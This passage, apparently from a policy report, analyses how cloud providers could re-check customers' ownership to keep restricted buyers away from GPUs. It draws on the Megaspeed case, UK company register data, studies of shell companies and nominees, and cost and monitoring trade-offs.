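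DayOne, a Singapore data-centre operator, told its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article that relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It began contacting lenders on 24 November, the day after the listing. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, which could run very roughly 13,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server, or about 17 times the number that crosses the licensing threshold. Another operator, Bridge Data Centres, had already removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after the US investigation began.

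Both landlords appear to have acted because of the US government. The public ownership record gave them no new reason to act, because the name of Megaspeed's owner had not changed since November 2023.

### What an ownership-change trigger would have done

The table applies the grades proposed in the previous section to the events that an outsider could have found.

| Event | Response under the proposed grades | What the re-check could have established | What it would probably have left open |
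|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of March 2023 | Full re-screen | The Chinese parent has gone and a BVI company has replaced it | Who owns the BVI company, unless Megaspeed supplied its register |
| Sale of November 2023 | Full re-screen | The owner is a Singaporean, through a company about a month old | Who supplied the money and who gave instructions |
| Director leaves, December 2023 | Quick look | One director remains | Why the other left after seven weeks |
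| Pledge to Apex, June 2024 | Question to the customer | An Alibaba company has a claim on the equipment | The amount, the purpose and any power over decisions |
| Swiftdata changes address, April 2026 | Quick look | An interior design firm occupies the new address | Where Swiftdata does its business |

The two strongest alerts would not have helped Nvidia, because it appointed Megaspeed as a partner only after the November sale. Asking at signup for every change of owner in the previous twelve months would have helped more, because the answer would have included both sales, a BVI company and a holding company formed the month before.

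A supplier that had approved Megaspeed before March 2023 would have received both alerts, but it might have found them reassuring, because the company started the year with a Chinese parent and finished it with a Singaporean one. Under a rule that covered only new owners from restricted countries, the supplier would have seen this as an improvement and closed the case. This is a good reason to re-screen after every change of majority owner, and to ask what the seller keeps as well as who the buyer is.

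The result of the full check in November 2023 would then have depended on the questions asked. Asking for the shareholder list would have produced Swiftdata's name and little else. Asking how a company formed in October had paid for its purchase, and who could sign contracts or dismiss the managers, might have revealed the former managing director's continuing role. Megaspeed could have given an incomplete answer, but the landlord's staff would have known who negotiated the lease and could have checked whether the form named that person.

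The pledge is the most useful alert in the record. A landlord that followed Speedmatrix in the Malaysian register could have seen it by about mid-July 2024, eleven months before Nvidia's ban and 28 months before DayOne went to its lenders. The landlord would have needed to watch its tenant, the subsidiary, because the parent's shareholder list in Singapore didn't change.

It is less certain that the landlord would have acted. If Speedmatrix had replied that Alibaba was its largest customer and wanted security for its money, the answer would have been plausible, and most providers at the time would have thought it raised no legal problem. Since 19 November 2026, a careful landlord would consult its export lawyers after the same reply, because computing for Alibaba above the threshold can require a licence whoever owns Megaspeed.

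## What ownership-change triggers miss

Some changes of control never appear in records that the provider can read, and a restricted company can also gain access to GPUs without any change of ownership. Other checks partly close these gaps.

### Stakes below the threshold

If five funds each own 20 percent of an English customer, none has more than 25 percent, so the UK register probably lists no one. The customer's entry would stay the same if a Chinese investor bought one fund's stake.

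Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, found that most holdings on the register are between 75 and 100 percent, which suggests that many of the companies have a single person in full control. The sale of such a company will normally cross the threshold. Ownership is more divided in start-ups that have raised money from several funds, and cloud providers have many of these as customers.

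Open Ownership's *Beneficial ownership in law* generally favours low thresholds but accepts that no single level suits every purpose. A provider can set its own level, such as the 5 percent suggested earlier for the signup record. English companies also update their list of direct shareholders in the yearly confirmation statement, whatever the size of the stake. The provider would still miss an understanding between two small shareholders to vote together, or a small stake in a company further up the chain if the customer left it out.

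### Control without shares

The UK register is also supposed to name people who control a company without owning it. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives as examples an investor with authority at board level and a relative who no longer runs the business but still approves its major decisions. But the customer has to recognise and report this influence, and an outsider can't check the entry against a loan agreement they haven't seen.

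The provider can ask for the agreement or look for a charge, the kind of filing that linked Megaspeed's subsidiary to Alibaba. But an unsecured loan normally leaves no charge, and a commercial relationship leaves no entry. If one Chinese client supplied 90 percent of Alder's revenue, it might have more say than founder B over what Alder trains. The provider would probably learn this only by asking who Alder's main customers and lenders are. If the answer is false, the provider's remaining clues are in its own dealings with Alder, such as a stranger who joins the contract talks or approves the invoices.

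### Nominees

When a nominee holds a company's shares, the register lists a real person who may have passed an identity check. That entry stays the same if the nominee starts holding the shares for someone else.

*Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) used more than 20,000 emails asking for shell companies or company bank accounts to measure how often formation agents (firms that set up and sell companies) offer nominees. Of the agents willing to do business, 14 percent suggested some kind of nominee service unprompted. Most nominee arrangements seem to be legal, so finding one is a reason to ask whom the nominee acts for rather than to cut off the customer.

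The free UK file lists every PSC, so a provider can use software to flag a customer whose owner also controls 200 unrelated companies. This should often catch professional nominees, but it won't catch a founder's cousin who holds shares in one company. Nielson and Sharman note that arrangements between relatives or friends may have no legal form. In those cases, the provider's best chance of spotting a nominee is to talk to the listed owner about the business.

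A recorded change of ownership can also be a pretence. Nicolazzo and Anastasio (2024), in *Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques*, studied European companies linked to Russians under sanctions. They started from ownership links in December 2021 because many sanctioned people gave up shares or management posts after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, sometimes only as a facade. A provider can likewise use its dated signup records to see who owned a customer before a change. If a restricted owner disappears from a customer's records, the provider should ask who paid him for his stake and whether he kept any rights.

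### Sales above a closed register

Tracing a company's owners across borders usually means searching one country's register after another. Tax Justice Network's *New report on how to fix beneficial ownership frameworks* (2023) describes an investigator who does this until he reaches a trustee who looks like an ordinary shareholder. According to the report, many beneficial ownership registers hold basic information on legal owners but not the full chain, which an investigator needs to confirm who is at the end.

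A closed register stops the search for a company's owners. The British Virgin Islands (BVI) and Bermuda promised to give people with a legitimate interest access by June 2025 but missed the deadline, according to Transparency International UK. The UK's rules partly get around this, because a person with significant control of a UK company must identify themselves even if they hold their shares through a BVI company. But an outsider can't check what they declare against the BVI's records.

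Combining commercial databases with company filings can recover part of an ownership chain. The Russian oil company Rosneft lists 22 subsidiaries in its annual report, but researchers who cross-referenced several sources found 632 (Gelfand, 2026, *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs*). This works for large groups because they leave traces in many places. A BVI company that owns one small AI start-up may leave none, and the provider then depends on certified documents from the customer.

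### False, late and missing filings

Until recently, Companies House asked for no proof of what companies filed about their owners. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an entry for a Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) reports that 282 of the roughly 4.2 million active companies on the register in August 2021 were listed as owning themselves. A computer can spot errors like these, but they don't show how many plausible names were wrong.

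Identity verification has removed some of the worst entries. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement and 11.4 percent were in a compliance or enforcement process, according to ABC Money. Companies House had found 14,000 inaccurate PSC addresses. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Companies House sent 983,000 letters about missed verification, and in May 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*.

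A company can't file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, so a late statement may be a sign that a director doesn't exist. The software company Shareflo counted 56,710 active private companies whose statements were between one and twelve months late on 1 September 2026, 139 percent more than a year earlier. Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen*, a Swedish report on the analysis, says that just under 39,000 were still late on 19 September. The directors of 5,321 of these had verified their identities for other companies, but there was no such evidence for the remaining 33,675.

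Shareflo believes that some of these directors can't verify themselves because they aren't who they claim to be. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and over 63 percent of the late companies were micro-businesses, which may just be disorganised. A provider can still treat lateness as a reason to question a customer. About 1.9 percent of the 3 million companies Shareflo examined were late, so a provider with 1,000 English customers might have 19 to question.

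A ministerial answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Companies House*, lists the government's measures of the register's accuracy, which include the share of companies with up-to-date statements and the share of appointments with verified identities. A company whose verified nominee files on time would count as a success on both. None of the listed measures shows how often the register names the wrong owner.

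American data on parent companies have problems too. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) compares two official sources that name the parents of US federal contractors: a lookup service for single companies and a bulk archive of awards. For 248 companies, both sources named a parent other than the company itself, and in 18.5 percent of these cases the two parents were substantively different. Some differences come from real changes of ownership, and others from late updates after acquisitions or from errors.

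The lookup service also kept old parent companies on file when it added new ones, so 1,065 of 4,424 records had more than one parent. A provider that switched from one source to the other could mistake a difference between them for a sale, so it should compare each source only with earlier copies of the same source.

### Companies that never change owner

If a restricted company sets up a customer itself and hides behind someone else's name, there is no change of ownership to trigger a re-check, so the provider depends on its signup check.

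The best evidence on how easily someone can get an untraceable company comes from field experiments. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed formation agents around the world to ask what a shell company would cost and which identity documents the agent required. They randomly varied the customer's nationality and other signs of risk to test whether agents looked harder at riskier customers. The first round, in 2010–11, had 7,146 approaches, and a second round in 2020–21 had about 5,400.

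| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted identification, but not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The published percentages for the second round add up to slightly more than 100. In the first round, 22 percent of the agents that replied did not ask for identification. American agents rarely replied, but 274 of the 660 that did (over 40 percent) were willing to form a company without it. Agents in Delaware, where Birch's founders formed their company, were among the worst. Agents in offshore centres did better than those in rich countries. In both rounds, agents also paid little attention to risk.

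Findley and colleagues caution that the pool of agents changed between rounds, so the slight decline may mean nothing. But there was no improvement after ten years of stricter rules. They also scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions and compared the 2010 scores with how agents behaved in the first round. They call the relationship relatively strong, which seems generous because the laws explained only 17 percent of the variation in their behavior.

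The experiments are too old to give current rates. The UK has introduced identity checks since then, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tightened its standard on company ownership in 2022. The emails also recorded only agents' first requests, and some agents might have asked for a passport before completing the job. The experiments can still show how gatekeepers apply identity rules when they don't know that anyone is watching, and the results were similar in both rounds.

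Banks did no better in a related experiment. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts on behalf of real shell companies, some of which carried signs of corruption or terrorist financing. The banks treated the risky companies almost the same as the innocuous ones. A cloud provider therefore shouldn't assume that somebody has properly checked a customer's owner just because the customer has a bank account.

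In 2019 FATF's own executive secretary, David Lewis, was harsher than the academics, saying of the measures that banks should take against money laundering, "There's a 100% failure rate" (quoted by Findley and colleagues). FATF evaluates countries one at a time, but nominee structures usually span several. Nielson and Sharman see this as a basic mismatch.

If a customer lends or resells its access, the provider would have to learn of it from the customer's GPU use or through a contract clause that requires the customer to name anyone it serves on a large scale.

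### Whether buyers will choose an unwatched route

A buyer who wants GPUs and knows that providers monitor the UK register might buy Birch instead of Alder, because US reporting rules no longer cover Birch. He might also not buy a company at all. On this view, the trigger catches only careless buyers, and the provider spends thousands of hours a year re-checking companies with honest owners.

There is good evidence that people with something to lose respond to ownership rules in this way. Gelfand describes a study of 71 companies controlled by Russian oligarchs, with about 1,800 affiliated entities in 100 countries. The share of oligarch-affiliated companies in tax havens rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 30 percent in 2023. Sanctioned firms in EU countries with ownership disclosure rules increased their haven subsidiaries by 55 to 200 percent relative to sanctioned firms outside those rules.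 The networks overall stayed largely stable, according to the University of Mannheim's *Updated Working Paper*.

Oligarchs had large corporate networks, good lawyers and years to adapt. Someone who wants an approved cloud customer's quota has to choose among existing companies, and putting a haven company above one of them is itself a change the provider can ask about. A provider can also make less visible customers harder to use. It could require Birch to send its operating agreement every quarter, while Alder, which has a public register entry, sends documents once a year.

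A buyer who forms a new company instead of acquiring one has to pass a signup check, but the experiments with banks and formation agents give reason to doubt that an average check would stop him.

The objection also doesn't apply to ordinary takeovers, which the trigger will usually detect. Nobody knows whether these are more common than takeovers made to get access to GPUs.

### Cost, time and liability

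The main reply to the objection is that a trigger makes evasion harder even if it can't prevent it. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, in *The End of Londongrad?*, studied a 2022 law that requires offshore companies owning British property to name their ultimate owners in a public register. After the law, purchases by companies from tax havens fell relative to those by companies from other countries. The fall remained when the researchers left out the havens Russians favour, so sanctions on Russia probably don't explain it.

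Some buyers may have switched from a haven company to a company elsewhere, though, which would lower one group's purchases, raise the other's, and make the comparison overstate the deterrent effect. The same doubt applies to *Ownership Transparency and Cross-Border Investment* (Amberger, Wilde and Wu, 2023), which used the different dates on which EU countries introduced ownership registers and found that investment from financial havens outside the EU declined. Wilde, presenting the same study, adds that investment from non-EU countries generally showed no such fall. Both studies suggest that registers matter to people who value secrecy, but neither looks at anyone buying a company for its computing power.

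For such a buyer, the cost of each GPU-hour depends on how long he keeps access. Suppose he expects to lose $10 million (an invented figure) by buying Alder and reselling what is left of it. If he uses the 1,000 GPUs for a year, the loss adds $1.14 to the price of each GPU-hour. If Alder files on time and the provider cuts it off 18 days after the sale, he gets only 432,000 GPU-hours, and the loss adds about $23 to each, on top of a rent of perhaps $2. Almost any other source of computing would then be cheaper.

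If nobody files anything and the provider finds out after six months, the loss adds only about $2.30 per GPU-hour. The cost argument is therefore strong when filings are prompt and honest, but weak for the buyers the objection describes.

Liability is meant to change this by making silence risky, but the penalties imposed so far have been small. The first three directors convicted under the UK's identity rules, in September 2026, were fined between £80 and £307 plus costs, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*. One had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague remain a director. Another 131 convictions, for failing to file confirmation statements, brought in £32,745, or about £250 each. Fines of this size won't deter someone prepared to lose $10 million on Alder. The threat of losing the GPUs, or of prosecution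 under US export law, is a stronger deterrent.

An experiment on sanctions suggests when liability works. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, emailed law firms, accountants and formation agents. Some emails used the names of six sanctioned Russian officials with only the middle initial changed, and others used ordinary Western names. They sent the emails before the invasion of Ukraine and again in May 2022, while the relevant sanctions laws stayed the same. The table shows how much more often firms ignored emails under the sanctioned names than under the ordinary ones.

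| Countries | Gap in non-replies, 2019–20 | Gap in non-replies, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| With a sanctions law covering these officials | 2.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Without one | 1.1 points | 14.3 points |

Before the invasion, firms treated sanctioned and ordinary names almost alike, although an internet search would have revealed the sanctions. Afterward they became much more cautious, even in countries where the law didn't require it. The law seems to have had some additional effect once people were paying attention. But the firms that replied to the sanctioned names were no stricter than before. In countries with the sanctions law, 21 percent of them (19 out of 90) asked for no proof of identity in 2022, compared with 23 percent for ordinary names.

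For cloud providers, the closest parallel is Megaspeed's landlord, DayOne, which moved to end Megaspeed's contracts after the US government blacklisted the company. A reporting duty that nobody enforces will probably achieve little. The new export rule and the Megaspeed investigation have made providers more likely to care about who owns their customers, but the experiment can't show how long that will last.

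### Periodic checks and monitoring of use

As alternatives to the trigger, providers can re-screen every customer at fixed intervals or monitor how customers use their GPUs.

| Case | Ownership-change trigger | Yearly re-check | Monitoring of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Alder, reported to the UK register | Found within weeks | Found within a year | Found only if use changes |
| Sale of Birch, with no public filing | Missed, unless Birch reports it | Found, if the documents are honest | Found only if use changes |
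| New small shareholder | Found only above the register's threshold | Found, if the customer lists everyone | Missed |
| Control through a loan | Found if there is a public charge | Found, if the customer discloses it | Perhaps new administrators |
| Nominee starts acting for someone new | Missed | Usually missed | Perhaps new users or locations |
| Restricted founder from the start | Missed | Usually missed | Perhaps unusual locations |
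| Lending or resale of access | Missed | Found, if the customer admits it | Best chance of the three |

A yearly re-check can find Birch's sale without a register. But a sale can happen at any time between checks, so on average the provider finds it after six months, when a new owner could have used 4.38 million GPU-hours on 1,000 GPUs. In the earlier example, Alder's sale appeared on the UK register after 15 days, when the new owner could have used 360,000 GPU-hours. Checking twice as often would halve the average delay but double the work.

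At the four hours per customer assumed in the earlier section, re-screening all 20,000 customers every year would take 80,000 hours, the work of more than 40 full-time analysts. Re-screening only the 1,000 customers that changed owner would take 4,000 hours. A provider could limit yearly re-checks to the 200 customers with the largest quotas, which would take 800 hours. SmartSearch, which sells identity-checking software, claims that firms still do 54 percent of identity checks by hand, according to Biometric Update's *Business identity checks face limits*. If that is roughly right, automation could reduce these hours, though SmartSearch has a commercial interest in the figure.

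Monitoring how customers use compute doesn't depend on anyone being honest about who owns the customer. Cloud providers already record which hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, and *Governing Through the Cloud* describes these billing records as very hard or impossible for customers to falsify. Providers may also record how busy each chip is and how fast data moves through its memory. They don't currently collect customers' code or data.

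A provider can infer only a limited amount from such records, though. Training a model and running one both need a lot of computing, as Egan and Heim point out, so it isn't always clear what a customer is doing. Some providers also sell confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. The identity-linked logs proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would make it easier to notice when strangers take over an account. But many customers legitimately serve outsiders through their own software, and the provider then sees only the customer.

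A provider can use periodic checks to estimate how many sales its trigger misses. Suppose the trigger flags 1,000 of its 20,000 customers in a year, and the provider then re-screens a random 500 of the other 19,000. If 5 of the 500 have changed owner, the trigger probably missed about 190 sales. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 60 to 440. It could also be higher, because the re-check relies partly on the customers' own documents and would miss a sale that those documents conceal.
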